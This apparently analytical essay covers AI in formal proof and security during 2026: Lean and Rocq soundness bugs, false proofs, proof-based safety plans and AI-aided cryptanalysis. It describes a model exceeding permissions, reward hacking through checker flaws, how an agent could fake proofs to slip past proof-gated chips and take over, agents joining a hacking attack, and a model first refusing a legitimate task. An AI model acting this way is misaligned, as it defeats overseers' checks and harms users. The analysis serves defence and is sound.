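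Nobody has shown that rewards for persistence in mathematics cause a model to overstep limits elsewhere. This case is weak evidence that they do, because OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics. The model's persistence may have come from training on many kinds of long tasks. The experiments by Huan and colleagues on transfer from mathematics did not test whether a model would accept that it had to stop.

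An instruction to persist applies to one task, while training that rewards persistence changes the model for every user. To test whether persistence learned from proofs carries over to other work, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same theorems, rewarding one only for finished proofs and giving the other some credit for correctly reporting that it was stuck. They could then give both copies unrelated tasks they could complete only by breaking a rule, and compare how often each stopped.

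There is some reason to expect a difference. Gamburd observes that a proof checker's verdict gives a model no incentive to write readable proofs. The verdict also does not depend on what the model did to find the proof. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". In pure theorem proving, this cheating mostly produces bad proofs, which a sound checker catches. A system with wider access can cheat in other ways that a proof checker would not detect.

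Developers can ask for persistence and still give a system an acceptable way to stop. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a research assistant from Google whose coding agents cannot declare their work finished until it passes tests and another agent approves it. If they remain stuck, the agent in charge tells the user what has failed and asks for help. OpenAI's fixes also suggest that developers can, to some extent, make a model persistent without making it disobedient. The company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so forgetfulness may have been part of the problem, and that training them to remember helped them keep to their limits for longer.

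Weinreich (2026) argues for complete opposition to AI in mathematics in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*. He suspects, but does not show, that any experiment with large numbers of unsupervised agents is unsafe, even one that looks harmless because the agents only do mathematics. The suspicion is reasonable for general agents with tools, since an agent's task does not limit what else it can do. It is much less convincing for a system like AlphaProof, where more copies and longer searches mostly produce more Lean tactics.

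### Relying on one company's account

OpenAI's account is good evidence that a single general model can do exceptional mathematics and also exceed its permissions on other tasks. The company had little to gain by inventing failures of its own model. The account also shows that tests before deployment can miss such behaviour, since the company found it only after employees had started using the model.

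OpenAI describes a few incidents but does not say how many tasks the model carried out, so readers cannot tell how common the behaviour was. Three incidents in 100 tasks would mean something very different from three in 100,000. Wood raises the same problem about the mathematics, where a celebrated proof does not show how often AI systems have claimed to prove something and been wrong.

The account also cannot establish the cause, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a similar model trained to be less persistent, or with a specialised prover given the same tools. The contrast with AlphaProof is therefore based on how the two systems work, not on an experiment that measured their behaviour under the same conditions.

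The evidence that the problem is now under control is weaker still. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with new safeguards and reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be low in severity. It also reports no serious violation in the several weeks after it restored access. But the company chose the cases, graded the results and had a commercial interest in using the model again.

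OpenAI published the unit distance proof, so outsiders could check it, and within days they had simplified and improved it. They have no comparable access to the records of the model's other work. Mathematicians have begun to complain of similar secrecy about results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October the company announced a proof concerning another Millennium problem but withheld its 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists examined it. Anyone who later obtains the text can check whether a proof is correct, but to determine how the model behaves, independent evaluators would need the full records of its runs, including the uneventful ones, and permission to test the model themselves.

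## False proofs accepted by Lean and Rocq

In July 2026, Lean and an independently written checker both accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture. Outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company or AI system that produced it, but only if the checking software works. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Tegmark and the AI researcher Omohundro base a plan for controlling advanced AI on such checks, and argue that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving a false theorem.

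### Safety plans that depend on proof

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a program would carry a proof that running it meets certain requirements. George Necula proposed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in 1998. Chips would run a program only after checking its proof, and other machines would follow the same rule. If terrorists tried to use AI to make a deadly virus, the design software would not release the design without a proof that it was safe, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones meant to spread it would not take off.

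Building such a program involves four tasks: finding a method that works, specifying what the program must do, writing it, and proving that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the specification to people, with help from AI, and give AI most of the rest. They would have AI turn what large neural networks have learned into ordinary code, because they expect the networks' inner workings to be too messy for anyone to prove much about them directly. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. One verifier for Metamath, another proof system, is only 300 lines long.

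"Guaranteed safe" AI is a broader family of proposals with the same core idea. These proposals add a mathematical model of the world, so that the specification can cover the consequences of an action as well as a program's behaviour. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, supports this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

By 2026 AI could do much more of the proving than when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the announcement of a bet between two specialists, says that tens to hundreds of millions of dollars of venture capital were going into software for formal proof. It also reports that some employees of large AI companies feared that freely available models would soon be hacking everything, and hoped to rewrite the most important software so that it was secure by design. But better provers do not produce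 a model of the world or specify what a safe system should do.

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a valid proof from true axioms cannot end in a false statement. But to get approval, an AI system only has to produce a file that a particular proof checker accepts, and that checker may have bugs. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a sealed theorem prover also assumes a sound verifier.

### The bugs of 2026

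On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug in the kernel. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). It could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if a malicious program was running in the same process. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug created no new danger.

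A more serious case followed three days later and concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a researcher who had helped to write a rival proof checker, published what looked like a complete disproof in Lean, which he had produced with the help of AI.

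The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains how the false proof passed both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The kernel did not check one part of certain complicated definitions, and the proof's invalid step was in that part. Nanoda did check it, but an older version accepted the step because of an unrelated gap. Nanoda's developers had fixed this gap about a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda.

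On 28 July, three days after the false proof became public, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to the kernel, and the developers posted a repair one hour after his report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announces the corrected version and is dated the same day.

A single bug of this kind affects every theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction. If 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 7 gives 0 = 7, and the same method makes all numbers equal. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a warning to a security mailing list, presented a "proof" that 0 = 1, and Lean's usual audit showed no suspicious axioms behind it. Brossard also complained that the project had no published security policy and no private channel for reporting such faults. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that this "is going to keep happening."

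The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel in the release of 10 August. Some fixed further soundness bugs, and others added checks in case an undiscovered bug remained. The release of 21 August, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), fixed three more bugs that could let Lean accept a false proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models. One of them was in the part of Lean that manages the computer's memory, not in the kernel's logic. An OpenAI agent also turned one of the kernel bugs into two working false proofs.

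The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), published on 14 September, explains that all three needed deliberately constructed input. A mathematician writing an ordinary proof would not have run into them, but they matter when checking proofs from an untrusted source, as the safety plans require. The developers added more internal checks, limited the size of the numbers the kernel will calculate, and stopped supporting old versions of an arithmetic library whose errors could have produced false results.

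Errors outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a few nonsensical lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security company found the flaw, which was in code that handles text, while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) had already warned that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in a proof's files can compromise the check.

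Other proof assistants have faults too, though Lean's get more attention because it is popular. Also in 2026, a researcher using Anthropic's model Claude found bugs in Rocq's kernel. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, about the Collatz case, mentions past soundness bugs in Isabelle and says a new one might turn up tomorrow.

These cases show that AI models can help find flaws in checkers, and that the July models were good enough to help defeat two checkers with one proof. None of the cases shows an AI system deceiving people for its own purposes. People went looking for the bugs or, in Kumar's case, used one in a publicity stunt for his company.

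### When training rewards a false proof

When developers reward a prover for every proof the checker accepts, a flaw in the checker is also a flaw in the reward. A model that exploits the flaw to earn reward without doing the task is reward hacking.

Training can spread such a trick quickly. Suppose honest attempts succeed 1% of the time, while attempts that use the flaw always succeed. At first, only one attempt in 1,000 uses it. The training software keeps the successful attempts, and about 9% of those use the flaw. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture, about 9% of its next attempts will use the flaw, and so will about 91% of its next successes. A second round of training, on those successes, would raise the share of attempts that use the flaw to about 91%.

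There is little evidence that AI models have found bugs in Lean's kernel by cheating in training. Max, the participant in the bet who expects a false proof to fool experts, says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported on purpose or discovered some when its models cheated in training. Lean's developers say the bugs were found through adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search, but they don't explain what OpenAI's internal models were doing when the models found them.

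The better evidence of agents breaking rules comes from outside mathematics. Max cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that hundreds of AI agents took part, and that they had adopted their goal of hacking the site from another agent, not from a person. The attack makes it hard to assume that agents would leave a weakness in Lean alone, but it is not evidence about how often provers cheat.

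Developers can take the simple precaution of including false statements among the training problems. AlphaProof's training already asked for disproofs as well as proofs. If a system proves both a statement and its negation, at least one of the proofs exploits a flaw, and the developers can find that proof before rewarding more like it. This precaution would work less well against a model that had learned to exploit flaws only on problems whose answers nobody knew.

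Max and his opponent, Thomas, are most concerned about what else the model might learn. Developers may use other AI systems to look for cheating, so a successful cheat would have to fool those systems as well as get past the kernel. A model trained this way might become very good at deceiving people. This is a plausible concern about general models, though the transfer experiments described earlier measured abilities rather than honesty. A prover that handles only formal statements would learn how to get a bad proof past Lean but would have no opportunity to lie to people.

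### What several checkers can and cannot do

One defence is to run each proof through several checkers. If each checker wrongly accepts an invalid proof with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all k checkers accept it is pᵏ. If p is 1%, two checkers both accept one invalid proof in 10,000, and three all accept one in a million. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the same argument without the formula, noting that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

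But the checkers are not fully independent. Lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the bug behind the Collatz disproof because its developers had adapted that part of the code from the official kernel. Of the three flaws that OpenAI reported in August, two did not get past Nanoda, but Nanoda accepted a false proof based on the third. If all the checkers share a flaw with probability c, the chance that they all accept an invalid proof is

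c + (1 − c)pᵏ

However many checkers people add, this never falls below c.

The calculation changes more if the prover looks for weaknesses in the checker. The probability p describes ordinary mistakes, and hardly any of those fall exactly where a checker is weak. A prover trying to get a false proof accepted would target those weak points, so the relevant number is q, the probability that a checker has some flaw the prover can find, which may be much larger than p. The table uses p = 1%, c = 0.1% and, purely as an illustration, q = 50%.

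| Number of checkers | Ordinary mistake, independent checkers | Ordinary mistake, possible shared flaw | Proof built to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.10% | 6.25% |

The last column still treats the flaws as independent and unknown. If a prover can exploit a known flaw in every checker, and the flaws can be combined, it can get a false proof past all the checkers every time.

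A single false proof cannot always exploit flaws in both checkers, so extra checkers remain useful. A false proof that Lean accepts will fail in Nanoda unless its invalid step also exploits a flaw in Nanoda. If only one in ten pairs of flaws could be combined this way, the 25% in the table would drop to 2.5%. Lean's developers draw a similar conclusion from the Collatz case, where the false proof needed two distinct bugs and the newest version of Nanoda would have caught it.

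Repeated attempts raise the risk here too, even if the prover has no goals. If two checkers together accept one invalid proof in 10,000, a prover that submits 10,000 different invalid proofs will probably get at least one accepted. Training like AlphaProof's involves far more attempts than that.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Using more checkers doesn't help if the specification is wrong, because they all check the same statement. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that produces a correct formal proof of something weaker than its user intended. The mistake is in how the task was defined, and people might notice it only when they try to use the result.

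A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. Jason Rute, who warned Lean users about misleading AI proofs in 2025, mentions this as one of the simplest tricks. For example, suppose a theorem states that a control system is safe whenever its temperature reading is both above 50 and below 30. No reading satisfies both conditions, so the theorem is true even of unsafe systems, and a kernel will correctly accept its proof.

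The disagreement over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a related but milder case. In a study published on 6 October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

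If Hansen is right, the formal statement is the intended one and the theorem is not in doubt. But someone who reads the paper to learn the method is reading an argument that no proof assistant has checked, although the announcement made it look as if one had. A company could cause the same confusion by publishing a readable explanation of why its AI system is safe alongside a formal proof of something else.

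Tegmark and Omohundro play down the difficulty of writing specifications, at least for simpler problems. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That requirement is easy to state, but its terms need definitions. For example, a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. A program might also change another program's data through a physical effect in the memory chips, which a model of the computer could easily leave out. Max cites a known attack of this kind as a reason nobody can guarantee security.

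Requirements about people are harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro leave complex requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and suggest starting with better-defined problems such as computer security. This is sensible, but it means the most developed part of the plan protects components, while the claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI depends on specifications that nobody has written.

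Max and Thomas suggest treating a new formal definition with the same suspicion as a new axiom. A definition that many people already use for other purposes is safer than one written for a single proof, because its users would probably have noticed if it behaved strangely.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released a four-page note and a set of Lean files. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. That is about 14 times as long as a 1.2-million-line proof about unit distances that Lean's website listed in its July news.

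Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all the arguments. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

Nobody has found a mistake in the proof, but it is included here because its length removes one of the usual defences, inspection by experts. Experts who looked at the Collatz disproof could see that it was a cheat. According to the bet, a trick in a short file should be easy to find, but one hidden among millions of lines is a much greater worry.

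Verification therefore depended almost entirely on proof checkers. One day after the announcement, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they first exported the proof as inert data, so that code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the check, and then ran several checkers on it.

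Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a record of his own tests, in which every file compiled without errors. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche, another checker, in just over three. Lean4lean also accepted every file, although five exceeded its step limit until he raised it. A separate reconstruction on an offline computer matched all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

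Some of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof. Mint, quoting the two communities, names con-leche and con-ron, while ENTER.CO names con-leche and Nanoda. Mint's account is more plausible, since Nanoda had accepted false proofs that summer. Such a guarantee lowers q considerably, but not to zero, because it depends on the checker's specification and on the computer running the checker.

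The specification is less of a worry here than for almost any safety claim. A statement that a large AI system will not harm anyone would be long and not already in a library, whereas Mathlib already contained a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland also found that the proof relied on only Lean's three standard axioms. Readers can therefore ignore most of the 17 million lines and examine the short statement and the definitions it uses.

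The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. It will consider awarding the prize only after a solution has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* allows for extremely long arguments, provided that understanding them does not in principle require proprietary knowledge or equipment. Anyone can download Alpöge's files and check the proof independently. Understanding it will take longer, but Rubinstein has already published a draft explanation of its methods.

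### The case that checkers are getting stronger

All of the known bugs have led to repairs, and the search for them has made Lean less likely to accept a false proof. OpenAI's models found flaws that people had missed, and its staff reported them. After the Collatz case, the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers. The successful check of the Riemann proof four months later used tools with much stronger guarantees than the two that had failed in July.

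Thomas, who writes code for Mathlib, bet against Max for reasons like these. They staked $256 on whether an AI-generated proof posted within a year will pass the recommended checks and occupy at least two experienced Lean programmers for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. Thomas expects more bugs and more cheating by AI systems, but he doubts that the cheating would survive close examination.

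His main argument is that tricks are brittle. A false proof has to get past the kernel, but investigators can also print it, translate it, trace how Lean built it or feed its parts back in. When someone wrote out the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejected it before it reached the kernel. An exported proof cannot run any code, so investigators can safely examine it with any tools they like. AI systems may keep improving, but Lean has only a limited number of places to hide something.

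Developers can reduce the number further. A rich logic makes mathematics easier to write but gives the kernel more to check, and definitions like those behind the Collatz case have repeatedly caused problems. One new tool translates them into simpler forms that a smaller checker could handle. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to prove lean4lean correct. If either project succeeds, Lean would come closer to the tiny verifier that Tegmark and Omohundro envisioned.

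Neither Max nor Thomas is confident that people will catch every soundness bug. Max thinks some may be very clever and well hidden, and Thomas says that finding one gap is much easier than closing them all. But Thomas trusts the Lean community to expose a false proof that gets through. They disagree about how quickly and skilfully people would respond, and the evidence so far favours Thomas. The Collatz disproof lasted three days, but reviewers who examined it recognised the cheating. But this was a fairly easy test, because Kumar was open about his proof and people knew that the conjecture was unsolved. A false proof of something dull, such as the safety of a software update, would attract far fewer experts.

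### From mathematical error to safety risk

In pure mathematics, a false proof does little lasting damage. The Lean community can repair the checker and recheck old proofs with it, as Brossard advised after the Collatz case. Any proof that depended on the flaw would then fail, and mathematicians would withdraw the theorem.

A false proof becomes a safety risk when someone acts on it before a second check can expose it. Brossard lists certification schemes that accept formal proofs as evidence, including those for aircraft, cars and national security systems. If a manufacturer had used a faulty version of Lean, the product's certificate would be unreliable until someone rechecked the proofs. He gives no example of a certified product with a false proof. But a dishonest supplier could submit a false proof, and rechecking it later would not undo a crash or recover stolen secrets. In that case,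 people would be exploiting a bug in the checker, and an AI system's role could be limited to helping them find it.

The risk is greatest where a proof check directly controls what an AI system may do. The chips that Tegmark and Omohundro describe run code only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets a specification. A general agent with plans of its own would have a strong reason to look for a false proof that the chip would accept. If it found one, it could run code that the specification was meant to forbid, and perhaps interfere with later checks. This could lead to takeover by a system acting for itself, but only if the system already had strategic awareness and a reason to escape.

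AlphaProof could produce the same false proof with much smaller consequences. It would receive a reward in training and move on to the next theorem. Its operators would have a worthless result and perhaps a prover that had learned to produce false proofs. The danger would grow if they trained a general model on those proofs or connected the prover to a system that acts on its answers automatically.

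Operators can keep a mistake of this kind from becoming irreversible by treating a proof as necessary but not sufficient for a risky action, and by waiting until updated checkers have re-examined it. They can also keep physical limits that no accepted proof can remove, such as the lack of a network connection. These measures give up some of the speed and certainty that make safety by proof attractive, but after July 2026 a plan without them would be hard to justify.

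## Proof tools used against software and encryption

A prover can do harm even if its checker is sound, its specification is right and it has no goals of its own. Someone who wants to break into computers or read other people's messages only needs the prover to return a useful result. Defenders can use the same tools, but the tools help them much more with software than with encryption.

### How the search for a proof finds flaws

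To prove a program correct, someone states a property that should hold for every input, and a prover searches for a proof. If the property fails, the same search can reveal which inputs break it. For example, a program might average two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum, on a chip that counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. The average of 200 and 100 should be 150, but their sum wraps round to 44 and the program returns 22. A prover can prove that the result lies between the two numbers when their sum is at most 255, but not when it is larger. That single failed case covers all 32,640 faulty pairs out of 65,536.

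Ordinary testing would find that flaw within a few tries. But if a flaw appears for only one value of a 64-bit number, a tester trying a million values a second would take about 290,000 years on average to find it. A prover can work from the condition in the code instead, and may find the value almost immediately.

Many tools translate the question of whether a program has a certain kind of flaw into a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, then look for values that satisfy them all. This is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. If no values work, the program has no flaw of that kind, and if some do, they give an input that triggers one. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, calls SAT "an engine for verification" in an interview that appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*.

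One worry is that strong provers will help attackers, who can examine other people's programs and need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with every flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender and the attacker each find 90, independently and at random. After the defender's repairs, ten flaws remain, and the attacker will have found nine of them on average.

The reply is that defenders can rule out a whole type of flaw at once instead of hunting for flaws one by one. If they prove that no input can make the program read outside its own memory, an attacker with a better prover still won't find a flaw of that type. Defenders can also do this before releasing the program, and they know what it is supposed to do. The attacker's advantage is greatest with old software, which rarely has a specification and would have to be rewritten.

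So far, the best-known AI discoveries of software flaws have come from general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every program its researchers tried. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that in October 2026 researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of the web. Another security company found the same flaws separately.

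### How much software AI can prove correct

Defenders can win this race only if proving software correct comes to take little time and effort. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) gives success rates for what Tegmark calls vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny was designed for writing verified programs, and its software fills in much of the proof automatically, which probably explains part of the gap. On the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

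These rates date from 2025, so they are probably too low for current models. But they overstate how ready the method was for large programs. If a program has ten parts and each attempt succeeds independently 82% of the time, all ten will succeed at the first attempt only about 14% of the time. At 27%, the chance is about two in a million. The checker rejects failed attempts, though, so the AI can try again, whereas a flaw in an ordinary AI-written program may go unnoticed.

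The rates also don't show whether the specifications required the right things. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved much of it correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not assume the code was flawless and give up, then had the agent test the program with malformed files. Over about 19 hours, the agent's tests ran the program more than 105 million times.

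They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two flaws elsewhere. One was the memory error, mentioned earlier, in the software that runs all Lean programs. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about, and where a malformed file could crash the program.

One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that did nothing to the data would satisfy this theorem. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send a file made differently. The agents proved other properties too, but the example shows how much an impressive theorem can leave unproven.

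Even 105 million runs cannot show that a program has no flaws, and this was a single program attacked over one weekend. But the pattern matches a 2011 test of CompCert, a compiler with a verified core, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisations. Proof seems to work well where people apply it, so attackers will concentrate on the unverified parts.

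### Why nobody can prove encryption secure

Defenders can prove less about encryption than about software. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on multiplying two prime numbers being much easier than recovering them from their product. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick. Finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and for products with many hundreds of digits, no published method would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. But nobody has proved that a fast method does not exist.

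Cryptographers can usually prove only that a scheme is secure if a certain problem is hard. A proof assistant can check the proof and rule out some design mistakes, but the proof still assumes that the problem is hard. The same is true of newer schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) describes decades of failed attempts to break them with ordinary computers and much less research into attacks with quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to solve some problems faster.

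A stronger prover might therefore find a fast way to break the encryption, if one exists. A failed search would be some evidence that none exists, but not a proof.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis claim implies

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how hard SAT is. The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, in which each condition joins at most three variables with "or", such as "A or B or not C". A problem with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations to try, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ if n is 100. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the hypothesis is that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst cases, for some fixed number c above zero.

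The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* describes the hypothesis as the claim that one has to try nearly every combination. That description is closer to the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a more extreme conjecture that Williams has long doubted.

OpenAI's algorithm is subexponential, so its running time eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c above zero. It also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether there are any. Researchers have proved hundreds of results showing that various problems in databases, biology and other fields have no faster algorithm if the hypothesis is true. If OpenAI's proof is right, the hypothesis is false, and those results would still be valid but would no longer rule out faster algorithms.

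The disproof would not settle whether P equals NP. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that this would take a polynomial algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and the algorithm in the disproof is slower.

A subexponential algorithm can also be useless in practice. Suppose the old method takes 2^(0.4n) steps and a new one takes 2^(50√n). Both formulas are made up, but they show the problem:

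| Variables (n) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2⁴⁰ steps | 2⁵⁰⁰ steps |
| 10,000 | 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
| 15,625 | 2⁶²⁵⁰ | 2⁶²⁵⁰ |
| 40,000 | 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

A computer that performs a billion steps a second completes about 2⁵⁵ steps in a year. The new method is faster only on problems that neither method could ever finish.

A cipher is safe as long as every known attack takes too much computation at the key size in use, and that amount doesn't depend on growth rates alone. The best published factoring methods have been subexponential for decades, for example, and RSA users have responded by choosing longer keys. The hypothesis is also about the hardest instances of a problem, while a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. The worst case can be very different from everyday practice, as with SAT, where verification tools routinely solve large instances.

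Interia GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* nevertheless warned that the result could one day endanger encryption. That would require a much faster algorithm or a new link between SAT and a particular cipher. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected encryption, and the company said it had checked and was reasonably confident that nothing would break. A version of the algorithm fast enough for practical use would also help defenders, who could verify larger programs with it.

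The claim has fairly good support. Anthropic published its own disproof within hours, and both companies say their models found the result on 16 October. Lean has accepted OpenAI's proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the formal version establishes a slightly weaker bound, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Williams and the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are organising an independent review, but they have said their involvement does not certify the result.

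### AI-assisted attacks on real schemes

AI models have also attacked particular cryptographic schemes. The clearest case is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for schemes that would withstand quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person in charge was not a specialist in lattices, the mathematics HAWK is based on, and mostly gave advice on project management.

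The estimated work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for researchers, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that this takes under four hours on one large server. The versions intended for real use were still much harder to break. The estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which would still take about ten billion years at a million billion operations a second. Nobody was using HAWK, and its designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July, the day after the announcement, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*.

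The same model made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form scrambles data in seven rounds, while the full AES-128 uses ten. The attack also requires the target to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which will never happen. The model at first declined to try, responding that improving on decades of work was impossible, and the researcher had to keep prompting it. Two people then spent nearly a month checking the result.

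On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that governments and companies have begun to adopt. The algorithm beats earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than any in use. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the standards. That estimate comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers.

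The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that the group expects improvements soon but does not know whether they could ever threaten the real standards. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, which make those standards efficient, and raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

The most serious result, and the one outsiders know least about, was announced in December in a joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company said that while testing unreleased models it had discovered flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on today. The flaws are mathematical, so no software patch will remove them. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not publish their methods, and they plan to move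 their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years early.

| Target | Reported result | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Work cut from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ | Broken, but only a test version |
| HAWK-512 | Work cut from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ | Impractical to attack; scheme withdrawn |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster | Impractical; full cipher unaffected |
| Problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Faster only for huge keys | Standards still recommended |
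| Some cryptography now in use | Unpublished | Replacement under way |

General-purpose models produced all of these results. In the HAWK work, they read the literature, ran experiments and wrote programs. Lean later checked the main claims of the lattice papers. An attacker with a practical method needs Lean less, because recovering a key shows that the attack works. Formal proof matters more for attacks that require too much computation to run, which are the ones defenders would like to know about early.

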